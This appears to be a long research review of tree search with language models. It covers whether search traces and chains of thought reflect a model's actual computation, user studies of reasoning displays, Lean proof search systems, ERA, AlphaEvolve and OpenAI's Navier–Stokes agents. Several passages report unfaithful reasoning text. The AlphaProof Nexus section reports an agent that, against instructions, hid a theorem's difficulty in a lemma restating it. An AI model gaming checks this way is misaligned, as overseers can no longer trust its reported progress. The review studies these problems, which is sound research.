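The same doubts apply to the text inside a node, because the same kind of network writes it. If the evaluator rates a position in the Game of 24 as "impossible, because the numbers are all too small", the rating may have had some other cause. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be self-consistent, describes checking such explanations by changing the factor that the model named as decisive and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. Here, an engineer could rerun the evaluator with larger numbers.

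The results don't apply to the controller's own decisions. The filler test checks whether a model needed its written reasoning, and a controller needs its scores because its code compares them. The results apply only partly to the links between nodes. If the controller sends the model only the numbers left in a game, the next step has to start from those numbers. If it sends the whole problem each time, the model might work out an answer internally and then write steps that lead to it. Every call would also include any hint in the problem, and the log would show that the model received the hint but not whether it used it.

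### Which earlier step mattered

Readers of a chain of thought usually assume that each step follows from the earlier steps that seem relevant to it. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested this assumption with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*. They deleted one sentence at a time from a model's solution to a school word problem and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, the deleted one had influenced it.

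Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions each. Each question asked them to pick the only one of four earlier sentences that had influenced a later sentence. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and those with experience of AI did no better.

In a problem about a runner called James, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters". The sentence that influenced this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model started its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find". Most readers would probably trace "Each sprint is 60 meters" to the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

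This definition of influence is demanding. Deleting the remark about breaking the problem down changed what the model wrote next, but not necessarily its final answer, and the models solved all these problems easily. The participants may have understood the mathematics and still failed to predict the model's next sentence.

In a search tree, the link from a child to its parent shows what text the model received, but not which parts of that text influenced the child. If a node contains ten earlier steps, the reader still has to guess which ones mattered.

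### Search traces that a network writes

When a model searches internally, its text can look just like a program's log. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, tested whether such text can serve as one. They used A\*, a standard search algorithm for finding the shortest route through a maze. A\* always extends the open cell with the lowest value of

$$f=g+h,$$

where $g$ is the distance already travelled from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the distance left. Here, $h$ was the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. The program wrote a "create" line whenever it added a cell to its list of open cells and a "close" line whenever it took one off, with the values of $g$ and $h$.

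The researchers trained networks of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A\* trace and a correct route. They wrote a checker that replayed every line of a network's own trace. It rejected a trace if, for example, the network had closed a cell that was not on the open list or given a route that didn't match the trace.

For some networks, they shuffled the training traces so that each maze came with the trace of an unrelated one. The table shows results on 1,000 new mazes of the same type as each network's training mazes:

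| Training | Correct routes, mazes without loops | Valid traces among these | Correct routes, mazes that may have loops | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes only | 10.0% | – | – | – |
| Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Shuffled traces | 83.3% | 0% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Correct traces, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 98.2% | 89.1% | 43.4% |
| Shuffled traces, then reinforcement learning | 99.5% | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |

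In the mazes without loops, a correct route nearly always came with a valid trace, so the "pronounced lack of correlation" that Valmeekam and colleagues describe is too strong for this case. The connection was weaker in the other mazes, where reinforcement learning weakened it further while producing many more correct routes. In a separate experiment, the share of correct routes with valid traces fell from 87.9% on mazes about as hard as those in training to 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

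The checker marks a whole trace invalid if a single line is wrong. If a network got one line in 1,000 wrong at random, about half of its 700-line traces would fail, so an invalid trace may still be a good guide to most of what the network wrote.

The shuffled traces are stronger evidence. A network that writes about the wrong maze can't be finding its route by following the text. Yet networks trained on shuffled traces did far better than the one trained on routes alone, and usually at least as well as those trained on correct traces. The researchers think a consistent pattern in the training text may matter more than its meaning. Networks trained on correct traces might still use the traces they write, but correct answers alone don't prove that they do. The experiments used small networks and one kind of puzzle, although fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a larger pretrained model, gave largely similar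 results.

A written search like those in *Stream of Search* is weak evidence of how a network chose its answer. A program running A\* writes "close" for a cell because it has just closed that cell, but a network that writes the same line is predicting what such a program would write, and its later computation need not be consistent with that line.

None of this affects a controller's log. Barring a bug, the log lists only nodes that the program opened and scores that it used. A\* has a further advantage over most language-model searches, because anyone can recalculate its scores from the map.

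### A reward that tracks progress

Some tree search research uses "interpretable" to mean something other than understandable to a reader. In *Interpretable Contrastive Monte Carlo Tree Search Reasoning*, Gao, Niu and colleagues (2024) improved an MCTS system for Blocksworld, the block puzzle that RAP also solved. Their evaluator combines three signals: the difference between a large and a small language model's predictions, the large model's probability for the move, and the large model's rating of its own answer.

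One study measured interpretability by comparing the reward model's rewards for moves with actual progress toward the goal, as calculated by code that applies the rules. In a ten-move puzzle, for example, a correct first move raises progress from 0 to 0.1. The rewards correlated significantly with this measure, and the study concluded that the reward model was highly interpretable.

The test, which involved no human participants, is better described as a measure of accuracy than of how easy the reasoning is to understand. A network that nobody understands could predict progress perfectly, and a rule that scores moves by counting letters would be useless despite being easy to understand. A reader can learn from the correlation that a high reward is usually a good sign, but not why a particular move received it.

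The same study also switched on parts of the system one at a time, which a modular design makes easier. On hard six-move puzzles, the search solved 55.9% with random rewards and 70.4% with the three signals. Better scaling of the signals, a better exploration constant and a new backup rule raised this to 80.9%. An engineer can learn from these results which parts matter on average, but not why the system made any single decision.

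### Errors that people found in search trees

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to directly testing whether people can find errors by reading search trees. It studied an AI player for Tug of War, a strategy game the researchers had built with the StarCraft 2 engine. Two players buy buildings that produce troops, which march along two lanes to attack the enemy's bases. In the AI player, one network predicts the next state of the game, another estimates the chance of winning, and a program uses both to search two rounds ahead.

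Five developers of the system spent about four hours examining trees from games the player had lost. They focused on decisions just before the estimated chance of winning dropped sharply. In one tree, a badly damaged base had more health a round later, which the rules make impossible. In another, the opponent had troops that none of its buildings could produce. A third tree gave the player a chance of winning after one of its bases had lost almost all its health.

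The group then wrote a script to look for the first error elsewhere, and found it shortly before the end in four of six lost games. A practical benefit of a stored tree is that a person can find one mistake by reading and then have code search thousands of nodes for the same kind.

The readers recognised these errors because the nodes contained plain facts, such as a base's health, and the rules were simple. They suspected that the network had seen too few similar situations in training, but they couldn't confirm that from the trees. A reader could find the same sort of error in RAP, where each node lists the positions of the blocks, but finding one in a half-written essay would be harder.

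This is still a small case study. Nobody checked how many errors a similar group would have found by watching the games without the trees, or how many errors the readers missed. The readers also knew the system far better than an ordinary user would.

The evidence that *Tree of Thoughts* makes reasoning easier to understand is only anecdotal. *iToT* (Boyle, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) presents a display that shows the model's proposed steps and how it ranks them, and lets the user add steps. In one of three case studies, a student wants to prove a statement about graphs (networks of points and lines). The model ranks a faulty first step above a correct one, but the student recognises the faulty idea from an earlier attempt and picks the correct one.

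The display showed that the model had ranked the steps wrongly, but not why. To investigate, a researcher changed the ranking instructions. Telling the model to prefer steps that "use more of the graph" didn't help. Telling it to prefer a global approach to a local one fixed the ranking for one problem, but didn't show how the model had compared the steps.

### Explaining the record in words

MCTS logs can be hard to read even when they are exact. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* that most users can't tell from visit counts and average values why the program preferred one action to another. They had a language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answer questions from the log. If the program had barely explored the relevant branch, it could run more simulations there before the model answered.

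The test used 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid game in which a player crosses slippery ice while avoiding holes. Fifteen of the 21 answers included everything the researchers had listed as necessary. In their example, someone asks why the player moved left. The answer correctly says that left had the highest average value, −0.733 over 363 visits. But it gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another, and it leaves out one of the available moves.

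A network writes a summary like this from an exact record, so the reader has to check the numbers against the log. Lu and colleagues left a user study for later. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (2024), an earlier paper on an MCTS route planner, had 82 people rate the quality of written explanations. Such ratings show what people like, but someone can like an explanation and still be unable to predict the planner's next decision.

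### Displays of a single chain

User studies have more often dealt with a single chain of reasoning than with a search tree. Researchers rearranged the chain's text into a diagram or a set of expandable boxes, so these studies can show whether layout helps a reader, but not whether external search does.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions of four to seven steps. Some saw plain text, and others saw one of three interactive formats, including a graph that linked each quantity to the calculations that used it. Students who saw the graph judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those who saw plain text.

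Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected everything would have scored 90% on judging whether solutions were correct. Finding the exact wrong step is a more informative measure, and students did so 85.2% of the time with the graph and 66.1% with plain text. However, students were not significantly better at judging solutions with the graph than with the other two interactive formats, which showed highlighted text or simple code. All three interactive formats also had a summary of the problem and coloured variables. The study is good evidence that a well-organised display helps people check short solutions, but weak evidence that a graph works better than other well-organised displays.

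In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested longer text from DeepSeek-R1 on 18 people. A second language model divided the reasoning into phases and summarised each one. Participants described the model's strategy better with displays of these phases and summaries than with the raw text (median scores of 1.5 and 1 out of 2). The researchers do not claim that the text matches the model's internal computation, so the displays may have improved participants' understanding of the text but not of the model.

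Participants in *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) could also change the reasoning. Its system, Hippo, turns a chain of thought into an editable tree and pauses for the user's comments. Sixteen people used it on personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over their parents' finances. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with editable plain text, and their awareness of the model's assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. But the dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study couldn't test whether anyone corrected an error. Seven people became more cautious when reading the final response and seven became less cautious, and the overall change was not significant.

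A controller's tree might help most with reasoning that changes direction. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions in a long chain of reasoning with corrections and branches. External search keeps each abandoned attempt in its own branch, so the reader doesn't have to work out where the attempt ends.

Keeping branches apart doesn't reveal false statements, though. In an example from the same study, a model says the Hubble Space Telescope launched in 1992, when it launched in 1990, and then subtracts 1992 from 2025. The subtraction follows from the premise, and a tree would display both steps without marking the error. The study's tool, ReasonDiag, checks facts with web searches and inferences with a logic program. A search tree has no such checks unless an engineer adds them.

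### The size of the tree

Lam and colleagues' program considered 20 of its own moves and 10 enemy moves in the first round, which made 200 possible states. It then considered 5 × 3 = 15 pairs of moves from each state, so a single decision produced 3,000 final states. The readers saw the best path first and opened others as needed. Even so, Lam and colleagues compare an unguided search through such a tree to looking for a needle in a haystack.

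Trees for language models are often smaller but contain more text. If an MCTS program runs 128 cycles and adds three steps per cycle, averaging 50 tokens each, the tree contains 384 steps and 19,200 tokens. That is more than the 15,000-token average that Felder and colleagues cite for a small reasoning model on mathematics.

A tree is easier to read selectively than a chain of the same length. If the solution has ten steps, a reader can read those and the two alternatives to each, about 1,500 tokens in all, and ignore the rest. This helps the reader see what the program chose and what it rejected. It is less useful for finding a good branch that the evaluator wrongly rejected early on, because that branch could be anywhere among the remaining nodes.

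Designers of displays have found several ways to reduce the amount on screen:

- *iToT* stacks steps that have the same meaning and lets the user collapse whole branches.
- *Atlas* (2026), a display for AI agents that do research, combines neighbouring paths that the agent ruled out into a single tile.
- *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025) groups 100 trees by shape, so that a user can open one from each group.
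- *VIDEE* (2025) changes the search itself. The program scores all the children of a node instead of a randomly chosen one, partly because this makes value backup easier to follow.

The first three hide detail, and a tile of ruled-out paths could contain the correct step B from the coat problem. Drawing every link isn't necessarily better. Felder and colleagues tried a diagram of nodes and arrows with four experts but dropped it because crossing lines made dense reasoning no easier to read than a simple sequence.

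### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have compared how well people understand a language model's external and internal search, so Besta and colleagues' claim that external search is easier to interpret appears untested.

Such an experiment could give people answers to the same problems, with one group getting the controller's tree and another getting a reasoning model's chain. Given the same reading time, each group would predict what its system would do on a slightly changed problem, or find and correct an error. A third group could get the tree's text without the scores and visit counts, to test whether they help.

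*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes a study in which 231 people tried to predict an AI agent's actions. Some saw the agent's rules as a decision tree, while others saw them as text or as a program. Unlike a search tree, which records a search, a decision tree is a fixed set of rules for choosing actions. On average, people predicted better with the tree than with text, but they preferred the text. However, people with little computer science experience predicted better with one of the text versions than with the tree.

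## Tree search in working systems

Google DeepMind and the company Harmonic have both built tree searches that find mathematical proofs. Their systems write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows. Most language-model searches have no such exact check on each step.

### Searching for a proof in Lean

A Lean proof starts from a goal, which is the statement to prove together with its assumptions. The user applies tactics, which are commands that solve a goal, simplify it or replace it with other goals. After each tactic, Lean lists the goals that remain, and the proof is complete when there are none. For example, to prove that $n\le m$ implies $n+k\le m+k$ for every natural number $k$, a user can apply the induction tactic. Lean then lists one goal for the case where $k$ is 0 and another for the step from $k$ to $k+1$.

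DeepMind announced AlphaProof, its proof search, in 2024 and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) explains how AlphaProof works and presents a small open version. Each node holds the goals still to be proved. The policy model proposes tactics, and Lean runs each one immediately, so the program gets an exact result where RAP had only its language model's prediction. The program discards tactics that fail and stores the result of each successful one as a new node. The evaluator is a critic trained to predict how many levels of proof remain below a node.

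AlphaProof can also add new proposals to a node it has already expanded, so it isn't limited to the first few samples as ReST-MCTS* is. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *REAP*, present an open system modelled on AlphaProof that uses the rule

$$M\le C\,N^{\alpha},$$

where $N$ is the number of visits to a node and $M$ is the number of times the program has called the network there. If $C$ is 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.5, for example, 25 visits allow 10 calls and 100 visits allow 20. A node that the search keeps returning to therefore keeps getting new proposals.

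### Tactics that split a goal

A proof by induction has to establish both of its goals, so the program can't back up values in the usual way. In REAP, a node's value is minus the estimated number of tactics still needed to prove it. Suppose the evaluator expects the case $k=0$ to take one tactic and the step to $k+1$ to take five. The program gives the pair the lower value, −5, because the average, −3, would make the pair look easier than the harder goal alone. Once the program has proved the harder goal, the pair's value rises to −1.

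To choose between tactics, REAP replaces the average score in the PUCT rule with $\gamma^m$, where $m$ is the estimated number of further tactics needed and $\gamma$ is a constant below 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a tactic that leaves two more steps scores 0.81 and one that leaves ten scores 0.35. When several goals all need a proof, REAP instead favours the hardest. AlphaProof does the same, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), because the longest branch determines when the whole proof is finished. Favouring the hardest goal also reduces the effort wasted on easy goals if the hard one turns out to be impossible.

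So the search again resembles a two-player game, in which the program picks the most promising tactic and an opponent then picks the worst of the resulting goals.

Some goals can't be separated. If a proof needs a number that is both even and greater than 3, a program that handled the two conditions independently might choose 2 for the first and 5 for the second. REAP and Harmonic's system, Aristotle, therefore keep goals together in one node while they contain an undetermined quantity.

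### Reasoning inside each step

*Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a search similar to AlphaProof's, run at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with a language model of more than 200 billion parameters. A move can contain several tactics, along with comments in ordinary language. The program merges nodes whose goals, assumptions and variable names match, which is easy because Lean's states are exact. It can also try to disprove a goal, and abandon the goal if it succeeds.

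Before each move, the model writes a hidden chain of thought of varying length, so each step of Aristotle's external search contains an internal one. Outside the tree, the model also reasons in ordinary language. It drafts an informal proof, breaks it into lemmas (smaller statements that lead to the main one) and translates them into Lean. The tree search then tries to prove them. If the theorem remains unproved, the model revises the list based on which lemmas were proved.

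Wang and colleagues found that after more reinforcement learning, their 1.7-billion-parameter model's proofs had fewer top-level steps, but each step did more. A single step might introduce an intermediate claim and call several of Lean's automatic solvers. A shorter path through the tree didn't necessarily mean less work, because some of the work had moved into the tactics the network wrote.

### Olympiad results

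Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 IMO, including the hardest. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on some problems, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours for all six. In 2025, Aristotle solved five of six, a gold-medal score, though a separate geometry program solved one of the five.

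Both systems updated their weights during the contest. AlphaProof generated variations of the contest problems and trained on the proofs it found for them. Aristotle retrained its model on records of its own failed attempts. The Harmonic Team say that, before the IMO, this retraining had let it solve difficult problems that the original model couldn't solve with the same search budget. The weights in these systems therefore don't hold only "static" knowledge, because the systems train on the results of their search while the problem is still unsolved.

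### What an exact checker removes

In an earlier example, overrated wrong solutions cut a program's success rate to 5% at 300 samples, even though 20% of the model's solutions were correct. If an exact checker replaces the evaluator there, the program succeeds whenever it has at least one correct solution, which has a probability of

$$1-0.8^N.$$

This is 89% for ten samples and practically 100% for a hundred. More search can still waste money, but it no longer lowers accuracy.

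The search still needs a learned evaluator even when it has a checker. In *IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, a language model's score guides the search and Lean determines whether a proof is correct. AlphaProof and Aristotle divide the work the same way, so a bad score can make them miss a proof but can't make them accept an invalid one.

Lean can confirm that a tactic is valid, but not that it is useful. In one run of NanoProof, 18% of otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal already on the path. Code can reject these loops, but it can't determine which of the remaining tactics will lead to a proof.

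Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. People translated the contest problems by hand for both AlphaProof and Aristotle. The risk of a mistranslation is greater when a system works on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two questions about the "density" of sets of numbers. The system answered them using one meaning of "density", but they were meant to use others, so its valid proofs settled the wrong questions. It later solved the corrected versions.

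Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their system on 492 conjectures about number sequences, which a language model had translated into Lean. As an extra precaution, the system had to prove that the formal definition produced the right first few terms before it could attempt a conjecture. It proved 44 conjectures that people judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

Even the exact check depends on the software around it. Kripner and Straka found that the tool they used to communicate with Lean had accepted some invalid proofs, so they export every finished proof as separate Lean code and check it again. REAP likewise replays the whole proof, since a tactic may have postponed part of the work.

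### The same medal without a tree

Aristotle was one of four AI systems that reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. The Harmonic Team compare them:

| System | Method | Check on the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmonic's Aristotle | Tree search over Lean steps, guided by informal reasoning | Lean |
| ByteDance's Seed-Prover | Writes a whole Lean proof and revises it | Lean |
| OpenAI's system | General-purpose reasoning model, ordinary language | Human judges |
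| Google DeepMind's system | Gemini Deep Think, fine-tuned for mathematics, ordinary language | Human judges |

None of the four systems solved the sixth problem. Seed-Prover used Lean and reached the same score without building a proof step by step in a tree, and the two systems that wrote in ordinary language reached it without formal proofs. But the four had different models, training and amounts of computation, so their equal scores don't show that the tree made no difference to Aristotle.

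Comparisons on standard tests have a similar problem. On miniF2F, a collection of formal competition problems, REAP solved 79.9% with 32 attempts per problem. Kimina-Prover-RL, a model of the same size that writes whole proofs, solved 76.6%. Pythagoras-Prover, which has four billion parameters and also writes whole proofs, solved 86.1%. But one attempt by REAP is a search with up to 8,192 simulations, while one attempt by the others is a single proof. Wang and colleagues say that the comparison isn't at equal compute.

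Seed-Prover has since solved 99.6% of miniF2F. Kripner and Straka consider it an open question whether tree search with small models can compete with large general models at equal compute. They suspect that a combination may be strongest.

### AlphaProof as a tool for another agent

Tsoukalas and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested such a combination in AlphaProof Nexus. They built four agents around Gemini 3.1 Pro:

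- The basic agent writes a Lean proof, reads the compiler's error messages and revises it. Its runs are independent of each other.
- The second agent can also send unproved parts to AlphaProof.
- The third keeps a shared database of unfinished proofs. A cheaper model ranks them, and a rule similar to PUCT helps choose which ones to develop.
- The full agent has both AlphaProof and the database.

The shared database is necessary because Lean can only pass or fail a proof. It can't show which of two unfinished proofs is closer to completion, so the agent has to rely on a language model's ranking. That ranking can be unreliable. In the highest-ranked failures, the agent often moved the whole difficulty of a theorem into one unproved lemma that merely restated the theorem, even when instructed not to.

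The full agent attempted 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and others, and solved nine. Two of these had been open for 56 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the simpler agents on the same nine problems. The basic agent solved all nine. AlphaProof, run alone as a tree search, and versions of the basic agent with smaller Gemini models solved none.

On two problems, the full agent was two to five times cheaper than the agents without a database. On most of the others, it was about half as cost-efficient as they were. The database seems to have been worth its cost on some hard problems but not on easier ones.

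The choice of problems favoured the full agent, because it had already solved all nine. The basic agent might have solved some of the other 344. AlphaProof's failure doesn't show that the tree was at fault, because AlphaProof also used a different network from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The failure of the smaller Gemini models suggests that the strength of the language model mattered a great deal. Tsoukalas and colleagues see a shift from specialised systems to simple loops of writing and checking, and say that the full agent's advantage may shrink as models improve.

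### Programs as nodes

Tree search has also been useful for writing scientific software, whose quality a computer can often measure. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA). Each node is a complete program with a score. A language model expands a node by rewriting its program, and ordinary code runs and scores the new version. In choosing which program to expand, the controller balances the best ones against less explored ones, much as in MCTS.

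Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 introductory Kaggle competitions. Its average rank was substantially better than the rank of the best program from 1,000 independent calls to the language model, and it also beat AIDE, an earlier research agent. Aygün and colleagues attribute ERA's performance to the tree, which lets it return to an older version of a program when a series of changes stops helping. Because they designed ERA to do well on these competitions, its results in science are a better test of whether it works elsewhere.

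One scientific task was to combine measurements of gene activity in single cells from different laboratories. A good method removes differences caused by the laboratories but keeps the biological ones. Because a measured score, unlike a Lean proof, may not hold up on new data, Aygün and colleagues had ERA optimise its programs on one dataset and tested the best ones on six others. They started separate searches from different ideas, which they put into the prompt:

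| Source of the idea | Methods tested | Methods that beat every published one on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods, or no advice | 11 | 6 |
| Pairs of those methods | 55 | 29 |
| Gemini Deep Research | 9 | 4 |
| AI co-scientist, another Google system | 12 | 1 |

The best program scored 14% higher than the best published method. It applied a known correction, ComBat, before another method, BBKNN. This combination first appeared in the 429th program of the search, and changing the code by hand confirmed that the combination was important.

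In ERA, a scientist can easily replace some of the knowledge by swapping one paper's summary for another, without changing the search. But the success rate ranged from one in twelve to more than half depending on where the ideas came from, so the search could improve ideas without making them all equally good. The language model still had to turn each summary into working code.

In another task, ERA wrote models to forecast COVID-19 hospitalisations in the United States. The standard benchmark combines forecasts from many expert teams. Over the 2024–25 season, ERA's forecasts had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast. However, ERA was tested retrospectively, whereas the teams had submitted their forecasts week by week.

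### AlphaEvolve's population of programs

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve also rewrites programs and scores them by running them, but it keeps a population of programs instead of a tree. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a cycle in which a language model modifies some of the better programs and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results.

An evolutionary search has to avoid concentrating on one kind of program, though it doesn't need to pass scores back to a root. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions two ways to do this. The system can divide the population into "islands" that develop separately, or use MAP-Elites, which keeps good programs of different types, such as short and long ones. These methods serve a similar purpose to the exploration bonus in MCTS.

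The two designs overlap. ERA's best results often came from combining two methods, which is also a typical operation in evolutionary search, and AlphaProof Nexus uses a tree-search formula to choose from an evolving database. In both designs, an outside program stores the candidates and a network changes them, and the main difference is how the program records the candidates' history.

Published results don't show which design is better. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open evolutionary system, matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine problems, but the two systems ran under different conditions. With equal settings and budgets, CodeEvolve did better than two other open evolutionary systems on six of nine problems.

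Users of AlphaEvolve also face a problem similar to stating a theorem correctly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that would guide the system to valid solutions. If the scoring rule leaves out a requirement, the search can violate it.

### Guesses about o1 and o3

Besta and colleagues named OpenAI's o3 as a possible example of external search. A commentary quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog also speculated that o3 searched over chains of thought in a way somewhat like AlphaZero's tree search, probably with an evaluator to guide it.

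Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* explored the possibility that the earlier model o1 did its "search" during reinforcement learning, when the model tried many solutions and training reinforced the successful ones. The finished model would then write a single chain of thought, with no program expanding a tree.

OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* says that reinforcement learning taught the models how and when to use tools, and that o3 keeps improving when it can think longer. This fits internal search, and DeepSeek-R1 shows that reinforcement learning can produce backtracking without a controller. But a program that generated and compared several chains would also do better with more time, so o3 can't count as evidence for either design without more detail about how it produces an answer.

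Published systems are a selective sample. Companies have more reason to describe a search that worked than one that failed, and DeepSeek's account of its abandoned tree search is unusual. A company may also keep its most successful method secret. Counting the published systems that do and don't use tree search is therefore a poor way to measure how well tree search works.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

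The largest search with a published description is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a fluid under a smooth outside force can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. About 10,000 agents worked at once to find the proof, using an internal model stronger than OpenAI's public GPT-6 Astra.

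OpenAI's staff made the first division of the work by giving some groups of agents versions of the problem that called for a proof that the flow stays smooth, and other groups versions that called for a proof that it breaks down. Aristotle does something similar when it tries to prove both a goal and its opposite. Agents could communicate within their group, and staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches.

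The staff then redirected the effort. Nearly 100 agents had taken about 50 hours to solve a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents there from other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later, staff used the coding tool Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance.

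In a tree search, a controller chooses where to spend more effort, but here people made at least some of those choices. OpenAI doesn't mention a search tree, scores for partial proofs or a formula for selecting among them in its account. Agents that exchange messages and combine ideas from several groups also don't fit neatly into a tree, because each node in a tree has only one parent. Some agents may still have organised their own work as a tree.

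The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. In the work on Navier–Stokes, they sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message. Most of those tokens were therefore probably reasoning, code or other work by individual agents rather than communication. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

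AlphaProof runs every step in Lean before continuing, whereas OpenAI's system completed its argument first. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the argument into Lean and verify it. An exact checker can confirm the result of a search even if it didn't guide each step.

According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy developed by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, so the agents didn't have to invent the whole approach. The strategy could have come from the model's training or from the stored copy of the internet that OpenAI let the agents read.
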